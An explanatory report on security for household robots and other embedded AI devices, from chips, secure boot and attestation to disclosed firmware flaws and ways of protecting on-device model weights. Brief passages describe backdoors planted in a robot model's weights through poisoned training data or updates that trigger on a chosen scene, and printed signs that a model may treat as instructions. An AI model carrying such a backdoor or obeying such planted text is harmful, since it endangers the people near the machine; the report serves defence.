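# Keeping AI devices and robots secure from manufacture to disposal

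## What an AI device contains, and who might attack it

Embedded AI is a trained model that runs on a device built for a particular job, such as a security camera, a heart monitor or a car, rather than on a general-purpose computer or in a data centre. A machine that also senses and moves in the physical world, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car, is called embodied AI, whether its model runs on board or remotely over a network. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of such machines, reserves the term for systems whose learned intelligence perceives, reasons and acts in a closed loop, which excludes a factory arm that replays a fixed motion.

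*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces embodied AI back to the rule-based machines of the 1980s and 1990s, whose behaviour engineers wrote by hand. Machine learning was first used for perception. In the 2010s it was extended to the whole path from sensor input to action, and in the 2020s large language and multimodal models began to do the planning. A current robot's behaviour is therefore determined largely by its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The weights are stored in a file that someone can copy or replace, and an engineer who opens it sees only numbers rather than readable rules.

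Engineers usually separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. The two overlap in a machine that moves because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure of perception.

### A household robot from the chip to the cloud

One example is a household robot that fetches, tidies and does laundry. It has cameras, a model on board, a phone app and an account with the maker's cloud service. Such products are very new. The robotics company 1X offers one called NEO, with US deliveries from 2026. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* lists the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

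The robot runs on a main chip that combines ordinary processor cores with circuits for neural network arithmetic. According to the repair site iFixit, NEO's main chip is an Nvidia Jetson Thor, and the robot also has two cameras, four microphones and radios for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. When the robot starts, the chip runs the boot software, which is part of the firmware (the low-level software stored in a device that starts and runs its hardware). The boot software loads the operating system, often a form of Linux, which controls which programs can use the memory, the cameras and the network. Each piece of software controls whatever starts after it, so altered boot software can alter all the software that starts later, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the problem.

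Middleware runs above the operating system and carries messages among the robot's many small programs. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name runs on top of an ordinary operating system. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a study of the Unitree G1, compares these programs to neurons. One program publishes camera frames, another reads them and publishes a target speed, and a third reads the speed and drives the motors. This design makes parts easy to add, but without access rules, any program that gets onto the message system can publish a speed. ROS 2, the newer version, can require identity checks and encryption, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often go without them because they take work to configure.

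The model may be a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions ("get the door") into robot movements. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), large models of this kind make roughly 5 to 10 decisions a second, compared with 100 to 1,000 for the low-level controller that carries the decisions out. The controller is the last software that can block a dangerous command, and the motors, brakes and emergency-stop circuits come after it. The G1 can move in 43 independent ways, called degrees of freedom.

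The cloud service holds the owner's account, relays commands from the app, collects data and sends over-the-air updates (new software or weights delivered through a network). It can also give people remote access to the device. If NEO does not know how to do a chore, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at a scheduled time. In a newspaper's test run described by Fortune (2026), the robot did none of its tasks autonomously. Owners do not always know what data their devices send out. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 kept connections open to outside servers and sent them sound, images and data about its surroundings without asking the user.

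Researchers divide this stack differently. Feng and colleagues use four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud, edge and data. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), which sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies of humanoid security, uses seven layers, from the physical body to the social interface, and has no separate layer for the cloud. Surve and colleagues found that security problems are concentrated at the interfaces between layers. Feng and colleagues describe an attack that crosses layers, in which an attacker corrupts training data or an update in the cloud. The fault reaches the robot in the model's weights and has no effect until the robot encounters a particular scene, when it affects how the robot moves, long after the break-in.

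### What needs protecting

Control of a robot's movement is the first thing to protect, because an attacker who has it could hurt people. They could also immobilize the robot and demand money to release it.

A model's weights cost a lot to train but are easy to copy. A rival who obtains the weights file has much of the product, and an attacker can take as long as they need to search it for inputs that make the model fail. The file may also reveal information about the people whose data was used in training, because some attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in the training set.

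Machines in homes pose a particular privacy risk because of the data and maps they record. A robot has to know the rooms to work in them, so floor plans, routines and voices accumulate on the device and in the cloud. Feng and colleagues cite forensic work that recovered cleaning histories and maps from the Roomba vacuum cleaner's cloud service, and a separate analysis showing that even encrypted traffic from robot vacuums revealed patterns of activity.

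Keys and the update channel matter because they give access to everything else. Anyone who can get the robot to accept an update can replace the model, read the maps and command the motors. The same update may go to the whole fleet, meaning all the devices of a type that one maker or operator manages together.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short number of fixed length, called the hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a line of text or the weights of a large model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash. Different files must sometimes share a hash, since there are more possible files than 256-bit numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do; the general method takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A robot can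 therefore check gigabytes of software by computing its hash and comparing the 32-byte result with a stored one. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who replaces both the file and the stored hash passes the check.

A key is a number that controls a cryptographic operation. In symmetric encryption, one secret key both scrambles the data and restores it, which suits files that the robot stores for itself, such as its maps. Public-key cryptography uses a linked pair of keys, a secret key that the holder guards and a public key that the holder gives to everybody. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the secret key can read. If the keys are long enough, no present computer can work out the secret key from the public one, though a large quantum computer could do so for the methods in common use.

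A digital signature uses a hash and a key pair to show who approved a file. To release an update, the maker computes the file's hash, then runs a signing function on the hash and its secret key to produce the signature. The robot hashes the file it received and runs a verification function on that hash, the signature, and the maker's public key, which it has stored since manufacture. The check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and was signed with the secret key. The robot needs no secret to run this check, so a thief who takes it apart finds nothing that helps to forge an update. But a maker can sign flawed software, and the signature on an old, flawed version stays valid, so the device will accept that version unless it has another reason to refuse it.

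### Who can reach the robot

An attacker on the internet may never deal with the robot directly. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, which draws on an interview with Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET, places the weak points around the machine: stolen passwords, the fleet management console, cloud services and the update channel. ESET sells protection, and its figures in the article concern AI agents in general, so this is informed opinion that isn't based on a count of robot break-ins. Still, the point about scale, that one console can command thousands of machines, is hard to dispute.

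A neighbour, or someone in a parked car, can reach the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios without access to the maker's servers. Someone nearby can also interfere with the sensors, because passwords don't control what a camera records. Laser pulses can add false points to the readings of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. A model that reads text in its surroundings may treat a printed sign as an instruction. Feng and colleagues recommend guarding against false sensor readings by comparing different kinds of sensors and switching to a safe mode when their readings conflict.

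Other attackers have physical access to the device, such as a guest, a technician, a thief, or an owner who wants to copy the model's weights. Engineers put debug ports on circuit boards to load and test software. If the factory leaves these ports open, anyone who removes the cover may be able to halt the processor and read its memory. Makers should therefore lock or disable them before the product ships. More skilled attackers measure a chip's physical emissions to infer its keys, or disturb its power supply so that a security check goes wrong.

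Attackers inside the supply chain act before the robot has an owner. They may work for a chip designer, a factory, a software package developer or a supplier of pretrained models. Feng and colleagues warn that ordinary functional tests often miss malicious circuits, because attackers design these circuits to stay inactive until a specific trigger occurs.

A device's next owner also gets any data the previous owner left on it. *PTMF* (2025), a method for finding privacy threats in connected devices, notes that obsolete devices often retain sensitive data. The people it lists who might expose or use that data include skilled outsiders seeking identities, insiders who disclose it by accident, and investigators. Subscriptions could make such handovers routine, since subscribers to 1X's NEO robot can send it back to the company at the end of their term. The previous owner can also be a threat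 if their phone app still connects to the device.

### From design to retirement

Different people can touch the robot at different times, so its security has to change hands along with it.

| Stage | What happens to the household robot | Who has physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers choose the chip, the security checks and the fallback behaviour | Maker and suppliers |
| Manufacture | The factory installs the first keys and software | Chip and assembly plants, carriers |
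| Set-up | The owner links the robot to Wi-Fi, app and account | Owner, installer |
| Operation | The robot works, records and receives updates | Household, guests |
| Repair | A technician opens it and replaces parts | Repair staff |
| End of support | The maker stops sending security fixes | Household, guests |
| Retirement | The owner wipes, sells, returns or scraps it | Next owner, recycler, finder |

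End of support and retirement can be years apart, because a robot can keep working without security fixes. The chip has its own life cycle. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) follows a chip from its first power-on, in a test facility that may be untrustworthy, through packaging, deployment and recall to an end-of-life state. In that state, the security block erases its keys and identifiers and keeps only the record of its life-cycle stage.

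Much of this applies to phones and servers too. The first difference is who can get hold of the hardware. A server is kept in a locked building and a phone is usually in its owner's pocket, but Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work in hospitals, factories and public places where anyone can walk up to them. A designer has to assume that an attacker will own at least one robot and have unlimited time with it. If ten thousand robots share a secret key, an attacker who extracts it from one robot has the key for all of them.

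Another difference is how long the equipment stays in use. A car or factory arm may last 10 to 20 years, though household humanoids are too new for anyone to know their lifespan. Yang and colleagues observe that models and software interfaces change often while the equipment stays in place for years, so uneven updates can leave parts that no longer work safely together. *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (2026), which uses a smart fridge as its main example, adds two hazards that existing approaches omit when they address the risks of devices in use: makers lose interest in discontinued products, and people who understand the old technology become hard to find.

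A fault can also cause an injury that no software patch can undo. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian when its software misclassified the situation and made the car pull over instead of staying stopped. No attacker was involved, but one could cause the same manoeuvre by corrupting the model or falsifying a sensor reading. Switching off a server is the usual response to a suspected break-in, but switching off a machine that is carrying something heavy may be dangerous.

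Even the time that a security check takes has a physical price. The distance that a robot must keep from a person is roughly

S = v<sub>h</sub>(T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>T<sub>r</sub> + v<sub>r</sub>²/2a + m

where v<sub>h</sub> and v<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot, T<sub>r</sub> is the robot's reaction time, T<sub>s</sub> its stopping time, a its braking deceleration, and m a margin for measurement error and an outstretched arm. In a hypothetical case that Yang and colleagues work through, the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1.0, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With a margin of 0.33 metres, the distance comes to 1.90 metres. Every further tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. Authenticating a short message usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so the sum is no argument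 against encrypting commands. It does mean that slow checks, such as hashing a whole model, belong outside the control loop.

There is less research on the end of a device's life than on earlier stages. Feng and colleagues sort software protections into secure development, deployment, monitoring during operation, and evaluation, with no stage for retirement. Yang and colleagues compare 21 other surveys and credit only two, both about conventional digital AI, with covering the full life cycle. They use the comparison to show what is new in their own paper, and they define a full life cycle as running from research to "continuous improvement", so even those two surveys may not cover disposal. Yang and colleagues' own model has five core stages, the last of which is deployment.

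They do briefly describe what goes wrong at retirement or transfer: unsupported hardware stays in use, old integrations keep retired models accessible, and a careless handover removes safety controls or leaves nobody responsible for monitoring. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), from research on human-robot interaction, adds that a robot that has adapted to its user holds a learned model of that person as well as recordings, and whoever retires the robot has to decide what happens to both.

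## Starting from trusted hardware: secure boot and attestation

A signature check gives no protection if an attacker can replace the software that performs it. Engineers therefore put the first check in hardware that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that a device trusts without checking, and from which all other checks start. Secure boot and attestation both build on it. In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next before running it. In attestation, the device produces a signed report of what software it is running, which another party can check. A household robot can use secure boot without a network connection, but attestation needs that other party, usually the maker's fleet service, to read the report and act on it.

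### From fixed code to an unlocked disk

When the robot powers on, its processor first runs a small program called the boot ROM. The chipmaker builds this program into the circuit, so every chip of that version has the same one, and neither an attacker nor an update can change it. Nothing checks the boot ROM, but because it can't change, a buyer can be confident that it is the program the chipmaker designed. That program may still contain mistakes.

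The boot ROM needs the robot maker's public key, but the chipmaker sells the same chip to many companies and can't build one company's key into it. The robot maker therefore records its key in fuses, tiny circuit elements that each store one bit and can't be reset once burned. A public key can be thousands of bits long and fuses are scarce, so the maker usually burns only a hash of the key and stores the full key in ordinary memory, next to the boot software. At every start, the boot ROM hashes the stored key and compares the result with the fuses. A match confirms that the key is the one the maker chose at the factory. The check can't detect whether someone has stolen the corresponding secret key, which a thief could use to sign software that the whole fleet would accept. Some chips have room for several hashes, so a maker can retire a stolen key by burning another fuse. The signature method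 usually can't be changed, so a robot may still be in use after its method is no longer secure.

The boot ROM then uses the key to verify the first bootloader, a program that prepares the memory and loads the next stage. The bootloader verifies the firmware that follows, and the firmware verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux devices, the kernel usually comes with a small temporary file system called the initrd, which contains a script that prepares the main disk.

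If the boot ROM is sound and each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid, then every program in this chain has the maker's approval. One faulty stage is enough to break this guarantee, because an attacker who controls it can skip every later check. Secure boot also checks software only as it loads. It won't detect an attacker who breaks into the operating system afterward, although a restart will remove any malicious code that was only in working memory.

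The last step is to unlock the encrypted disk, which holds the maps, the recordings and usually the model's weights. A laptop's owner can type a password, but a robot that restarts at night has to get the key by itself. Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, a September 2026 report for the security company ONEKEY, describes how this works on NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which are common in robots, drones and smart cameras. The factory installs the main partition unencrypted. At the first start, the script in the initrd requests a passphrase from a program in the trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system and used for keys and secret computation. The script encrypts the partition with that passphrase and requests it again at every later start. The isolated program derives the passphrase from a stored key and the partition's identifier, so each partition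 has its own, and even the person who installed the software doesn't know it.

A thief who removes an encrypted disk from a robot gets only scrambled data. But once the robot has unlocked the disk, any program with enough permissions can read it. Disk encryption also doesn't necessarily reveal changes to the data, so a maker that wants to be sure the model's weights are unchanged needs a separate check.

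### A flaw in Jetson's start-up script

Kaiser found a way to extract the disk key from a Jetson through its start-up script, which NVIDIA supplies and which passes the signature check. The script read a settings file from an unencrypted part of the disk and ran some of the file's text as a command. Someone with physical access to the device could use this to take full control early in the start-up, while the isolated program was still answering requests for the passphrase, and then read or alter everything on the disk. Kaiser confirmed the attack on a working device with an encrypted disk and rated its severity at 7.0 out of 10. Secure boot didn't stop the attack because every program that ran was genuine and the signatures didn't cover the settings file.

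NVIDIA had already fixed a similar flaw in the same stage of start-up. It let someone with physical access insert incorrect command-line arguments, according to a record published on 31 March 2026 in the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency. The releases that fixed that flaw in two branches of NVIDIA's Jetson Linux are on Kaiser's list of vulnerable versions, so a robot maker who updated promptly in the spring still had the second flaw.

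| Jetson Linux branch | Affected by the March flaw | Affected by Kaiser's flaw | Kaiser's flaw fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Before 35.6.4 | 35.6.4 | 35.6.5 |
| 36 | Before 36.5 | 36.5.0 | 36.5.2 |
| 38 | 38.2 | 38.2.0, 38.2.1, 38.4.0 | No fix by 3 September 2026 |
| 39 | Not listed | 39.2.0 | 39.2.1 |

The flaw affected the Xavier, Orin and Thor series. When Kaiser published, there was no fix for the 38 branch, which supports only two Thor modules, the T5000 and T4000. 1X's NEO robot contains a Thor, but robot makers can write their own start-up software, so NEO wasn't necessarily vulnerable.

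ONEKEY found the flaw during an audit on 13 May 2026 and reported it to NVIDIA a week later, giving it the usual 90 days before publication. NVIDIA confirmed on 17 June that it could reproduce the problem. On 13 August it wrote that it had a fix, was about to inform its partners and needed more time. ONEKEY extended the deadline to 1 September and asked to see the partner advisory, but NVIDIA refused to share it. Kaiser published on 3 September, 106 days after the report, when NVIDIA had still not issued a public advisory. ONEKEY sells security services and benefits from such findings, but NVIDIA's confirmation and fixes leave little doubt that the flaw was real. Kaiser considers NVIDIA's overall design sound.

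A software update can repair this layer. NVIDIA removed the instructions that ran text as commands and added checks on the format of each setting. But the update doesn't change a disk key that somebody has already copied, so a maker who suspects a theft also has to re-encrypt the disk under a new key. Someone with physical access to the robot could also try to reinstall the old script, whose signature is still valid. Preventing this requires rollback protection, which stops a device from accepting an older, flawed version.

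### Blank fuses and default keys

Kaiser recommends that makers who can't install the fix at once lock the start-up settings menu with a password and remove the pause in which a user can open it. This is enough to stop a casual attacker. But Jetson stores the relevant settings in an encrypted block of flash memory and derives the block's encryption key from another key, OemK1, which the robot maker is supposed to burn into fuses. If the maker leaves OemK1 at its default, a skilled attacker can skip the menu and replace the block. Kaiser therefore advises makers who face such attackers to burn their own OemK1, and ideally also the SecurityMode fuse, which puts the chip into its production configuration.

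Factories can easily miss the step of burning the public-key fuses. Chips for general sale usually arrive with these fuses blank, because developers need to load unsigned software while they build the product. If the factory never burns them, the boot ROM has no key to check against and secure boot doesn't take effect. The robot works just as well, so the owner won't notice and an ordinary functional test won't detect the problem. Factories also have a reason to put the step off, since they can't undo it and a board with the wrong hash in its fuses will reject the maker's own software and may have to be scrapped. An inspector can catch the omission by trying to start a sample of finished robots with unsigned software, which they should reject.

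Software must not be able to read a secret key stored in fuses, although anyone can safely read a public-key hash. Chip designers therefore often connect the secret fuses directly to an encryption circuit, so that a program can use the circuit to encrypt data without receiving the key. Other designs store secrets in a separate security chip, which can protect them even if an attacker takes over the main processor.

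A separate security chip doesn't help much if the maker puts the same secret in every chip. *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices by the American non-profit MITRE, describes research on Siemens S7-1500 controllers, which run industrial machinery. Siemens gave each controller a security chip, but every chip in the product line contained identical cryptographic material. An attacker could remove the chip from one controller and use it to produce altered firmware that another controller would accept.

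### Flaws that no update can repair

Makers can usually update the firmware that runs between the boot ROM and the operating system, though not always quickly. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that underlies the start-up firmware of most servers. Anthropic found the flaw with an internal research model and helped to patch it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) adds that Google's AI found the flaw independently and that attackers can use it to bypass secure boot. Anthropic warns that the patch could take months to reach machines in use.

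Nobody can patch a flaw in a boot ROM after the chip leaves the factory. Elise Amber Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2025, revealed such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in the Magic Leap One headset and in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers. Katze began with the headset, after Magic Leap disabled the activation servers the device needed to work. She first found flaws in the bootloader. One let her run her own code, and another let her changes survive a restart. A maker that still supports its product could correct both with an update.

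She then attacked the preceding boot stage, the code in the Tegra X2's boot ROM. Outsiders couldn't read this code directly, so she copied it from a development board using fault injection, which disturbs a chip's operation until one of its protections fails. She found a flaw in the code's USB recovery mode. Exploiting it was difficult, but she eventually got her own code to run at the chip's highest privilege level. The flaw exists in every Tegra X2, and the attack also works on Tesla's hardware.

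Katze's attack needs a USB connection to the computer, so it cannot take over cars through the internet. It matters most for machines in other people's hands, because whoever holds one can replace its software from the first stage onwards and can probably read any secrets the chip makes available to that software. Keeping the boot ROM secret only delayed the discovery, since every chip contains the same code and Katze needed to copy it only once.

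Other chips have had similar flaws. MITRE describes one in the recovery mode of the Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch games console, where too much incoming data could overwrite neighbouring memory. Nintendo could fix it only in newly made consoles. In June 2026, Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The flaw combined a hardware bug in the USB controller with a mistake in how the firmware configured the controller.

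All three attacks came in through USB. A recovery mode lets a factory or repair shop load software onto a chip that can't start normally, so the boot ROM has to process USB data before verifying it. USB is a complicated protocol, and any mistake in the ROM's handling of it is permanent. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the recovery code very small or by adding a fuse that disables the mode after manufacture. However, a robot without a recovery mode may be impossible to restore after a failed update.

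MITRE concludes that devices with a flawed root of trust may have to be replaced, and Paradigm Shift calls newer hardware the most effective remedy. A robot or car might need only a new computer board, if the maker still produces one that fits. Until then, an operator can block access to the port, which slows an attack but doesn't fix the flaw.

### Reporting to a remote checker

Secure boot leaves the maker unable to tell which software a particular robot started with. For attestation, each start-up stage hashes the next one before running it, an operation that engineers call measuring. The chip combines the hash with the contents of a register that software can't set directly:

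R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ h)

Here H is the hash function, h is the hash of the next program, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The register returns to its starting value, usually zero, only when the chip restarts. After three programs, it contains H(H(H(0 ‖ h<sub>1</sub>) ‖ h<sub>2</sub>) ‖ h<sub>3</sub>), which depends on every program and their order.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the second program. The first program is still genuine and records the replacement's hash before running it. The malicious program can add further measurements, but restoring the register to its expected value would require an input that produces one particular hash, and finding one takes about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts with SHA-256. The root of trust has to make the first measurement, because a malicious program that measured itself could record any hash.

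To check a robot, the fleet service sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the register's contents and this number with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The service verifies the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the register with the value it expects. Without the random number, an attacker could record a signed report from an unmodified robot, change the robot's software, and then send the old report again.

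The robots in a fleet rarely all run the same combination of versions. If there are five stages and the maker accepts four versions of each, there are 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, acceptable register values. The robot therefore usually sends a list of the individual hashes as well. The service recalculates the register from the list. If the result matches the signed value, the service can then check each entry against the 20 accepted hashes.

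A correct report proves that a chip with that key recorded those hashes since its last restart, but not that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has altered it in memory since it was measured. Attestation also covers only what the designers chose to measure. During the attack that Kaiser found, the start-up script was unchanged, so a report that covered only programs would have looked normal. If the robot had also measured the settings file before using it, the register would have had an unexpected value. The model needs to be measured too, because otherwise a robot can report the right operating system while running the wrong weights.

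Some chips derive their keys from the measurements, following a standard called DICE. Each boot stage computes a new secret from its own secret and the hash of the next program. It passes on only the new secret and erases or locks its own. An altered program therefore receives a different secret and can't produce signatures that pass the service's checks.

### A gap between the check and the use

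Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, is one design that supports DICE. It measures a chip's software, holds the chip's identity and authorises firmware updates, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), which summarises an outside review of an early version. Microsoft paid for the review. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, defines functions that the chips of any device in a cloud platform must have. The specification wasn't written for robots, but anyone can read Caliptra's source code, whereas Katze had to attack a chip to see NVIDIA's.

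Later searches still found mistakes. In December 2026, Anthropic's red team, which looks for security flaws, published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*. A logic bug makes software break a rule it should follow, often without crashing, so it is hard for automated tests to detect. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Caliptra among the projects in which the team found new bugs, along with macOS and parts of Linux.

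A Caliptra flaw that became public in August 2026 is a bug of this kind. Its entry in the OSV vulnerability database doesn't list who found it, so it may not be the one that Anthropic reported. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a mistake in Caliptra's boot ROM that affects restarts after a firmware update. The ROM verified the new firmware in one area of memory and then loaded it from there, without making sure the area was protected. Other software on the chip could change the firmware between the two steps. The chip would then run the altered version, while its attestation reports still contained the hash of the original. A remote checker would receive a valid signature, a fresh random number and the correct hash, with no sign that the firmware had changed.

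An attacker could do this only after taking over the firmware of a neighbouring controller on the same chip, and the entry rates the severity as medium, at 5.7 out of 10. It lists version 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed. Either way, correcting a boot ROM's source code helps only chips that have not yet been made. The owner of an existing chip has to keep the neighbouring controller secure, and that controller's firmware, unlike the ROM, can usually be updated.

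Such a bug is cheapest to find before manufacture, and Anthropic's experiments suggest a way to find more of them. The team tested its methods on 21 known bugs in four other software projects. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also stated the rule that the code was supposed to follow. A chip designer can write down such rules in advance, for instance that the chip must run exactly the code it verified. Newer models need less help. From the source code alone, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs, while the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one. Attackers will have similar tools, and a boot ROM that passes review today has to withstand whatever they can use for as long as the machine stays in service.

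## Protecting the model stored on the device

Secure boot and attestation can establish which software a robot is running, but they don't hide the model from whoever has the robot. A robot that works without a network needs its weights on board, and its chip has to decrypt them before using them. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are often too slow for language models. So whenever the robot is working, readable weights are somewhere inside hardware that the maker doesn't control.

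Many developers don't encrypt their model files. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of mobile apps in which most of the models had no protection. The other apps encrypted theirs, but attackers could still copy the weights from memory while the apps were running.

### Theft and tampering

A thief who copies the model leaves the original unchanged, so the maker may never find out. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the thief can study the copy in private and retrain it for harmful purposes, without the usage limits on the original.

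Someone who tampers with a model changes what the machine does. They might make it fail everywhere, or plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that has no effect until a chosen trigger appears in front of the camera. The people who tamper with a model are often not the people who copy it. An owner may want to copy the weights but has little reason to sabotage their own robot, while a burglar or a hostile technician might want to sabotage it.

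Encryption guards against theft of the model, while signatures and hashes guard against tampering. A maker that uses a freely published model doesn't need to keep it secret, but needs protection against tampering as much as any other maker.

### From an encrypted file to an isolated model

Encrypting the stored weights protects against theft with less overhead than other defences. On the small computer board that Wang and colleagues used, decrypting 8 gigabytes of weights added 0.9 seconds to loading. As with any encrypted disk, the protection ends when the robot decrypts the data. Giving each robot its own key helps less than it does with passwords or signing keys, because every robot stores the same model and a thief needs to decrypt only one copy.

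The maker can also keep the key off the robot until it passes attestation. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends releasing weights and keys only after checking that the machine is running approved software and that the model and its accompanying files came from a trusted source. Microsoft treats the release as a lease, which expires when new attestation reports no longer match the approved state. A robot with no connection can't renew its lease, so the maker has to choose whether it stops during a long network failure or keeps running on an outdated attestation.

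Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents even an attacker who controls the operating system from reading the decrypted weights. But TEEs were designed for small programs and usually can't use the chip's accelerator, the circuits for neural network arithmetic. Without the accelerator, a language model with 8 billion weights took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the board Wang and colleagues used.

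The TZ-LLM system lets the TEE borrow memory and the accelerator from the main operating system. It loads the weights in the order the layers need them, so the chip decrypts later layers while computing earlier ones. A driver of about 1,000 lines runs protected jobs from inside the TEE, while the full driver, which depends on an estimated 60,000 lines of code, stays outside. Compared with a similar system without a TEE, the first word took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and task, and later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

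TZ-LLM uses TrustZone, the TEE built into many Arm chips. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model, along with attacks that measure the chip's power use. That may be reasonable for a phone infected by a malicious app, but a skilled owner with physical access to a robot could attempt these attacks. A TEE also depends on secure boot, so a flaw in the boot ROM can expose everything inside the TEE.

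A less demanding design keeps only some of the layers in the TEE. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Amulet* that this leaves the other layers completely unprotected. A scheme called NNSplitter hides even less, replacing only 0.002% of the weights with wrong values. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) describe in *MirageNet* how an attacker can defeat it: when all the weights are sorted by size, the genuine ones form a smooth curve and the replaced ones stand out as clusters. The attacker then has to retrain only the replaced weights.

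### Disguising the weights

Another approach disguises all the weights so that an ordinary accelerator can compute with them but an observer can't read them. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, W. The TEE can hide W by multiplying it on both sides by secret matrices, A and B.

Suppose W is [2 1; 1 3], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the input x is (1, 3). The correct output, Wx, is (5, 10). The TEE picks A = [2 1; 1 1] and B = [1 1; 1 2], and the calculation goes as follows.

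| Step | Where it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the weights: AWB | TEE, once | [10 15; 7 11] |
| Hide the input: B<sup>−1</sup>x | TEE | (−1, 2) |
| Multiply the hidden weights by the hidden input | Accelerator | (20, 15) |
| Undo A: A<sup>−1</sup>(20, 15) | TEE | (5, 10) |

In the third step, B and its inverse cancel, which leaves AWx. Someone observing the accelerator sees only the first three results. These don't determine W, because any other invertible matrix in its place could have produced the same numbers with a different A.

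Masking a single layer saves the TEE no work, since undoing A takes as much work as multiplying by W. Masking a chain of layers does save work, because the TEE can hide the second layer's weights as A<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup>, where the A<sup>−1</sup> cancels the A left over from the first layer. The accelerator can then pass masked numbers from layer to layer, and the TEE handles only the first input and the last output.

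Real networks also contain non-linear layers, because without them the whole chain would amount to a single multiplication. The most common kind, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If the first layer's true output is (3, −4), ReLU should turn it into (3, 0). But the accelerator has the masked version, A(3, −4), which is (2, −1). ReLU turns that into (2, 0), and undoing A gives (2, −2) instead of (3, 0).

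Removing the mask before a non-linear layer and letting the accelerator continue could expose the model's weights. Anyone who sees enough of a linear layer's true inputs and outputs can work out its weights by solving linear equations; for a 2×2 matrix, two independent input-output pairs are enough. Many designs therefore send the numbers back to the TEE at every non-linear layer, and these transfers take up much of the running time.

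### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet keeps the non-linear layers on the accelerator. Before a ReLU, it replaces the mixing mask with a shuffle, which ReLU can work on because it acts on each number separately. A shuffle alone would expose the numbers themselves, so Amulet also expands each one into a block of multiples, using random positive factors, and shuffles all the blocks together. ReLU preserves these factors because ReLU(rz) = r × ReLU(z) for any positive r. The accelerator then restores the mixing mask. Each ReLU requires four extra matrix multiplications.

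Mao and colleagues tested Amulet with 12 models on a laptop with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as the unprotected ones, but were 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely in the laptop's TEE. Accuracy didn't change. Storage grew by 32% for a small image model, ResNet-18, and by 204% for the larger ResNet-152.

Those times leave out the fresh masks that Amulet needs for every run, which the TEE prepares while the machine is idle. Preparing a set took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 but 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 language model. A robot whose model makes 5 to 10 decisions a second would quickly run out of masks if each set took 0.72 seconds. TZ-LLM's overhead was much smaller, although it was measured on different hardware and models, which suggests that disguising the model is most useful on chips whose TEE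 can't take control of the accelerator.

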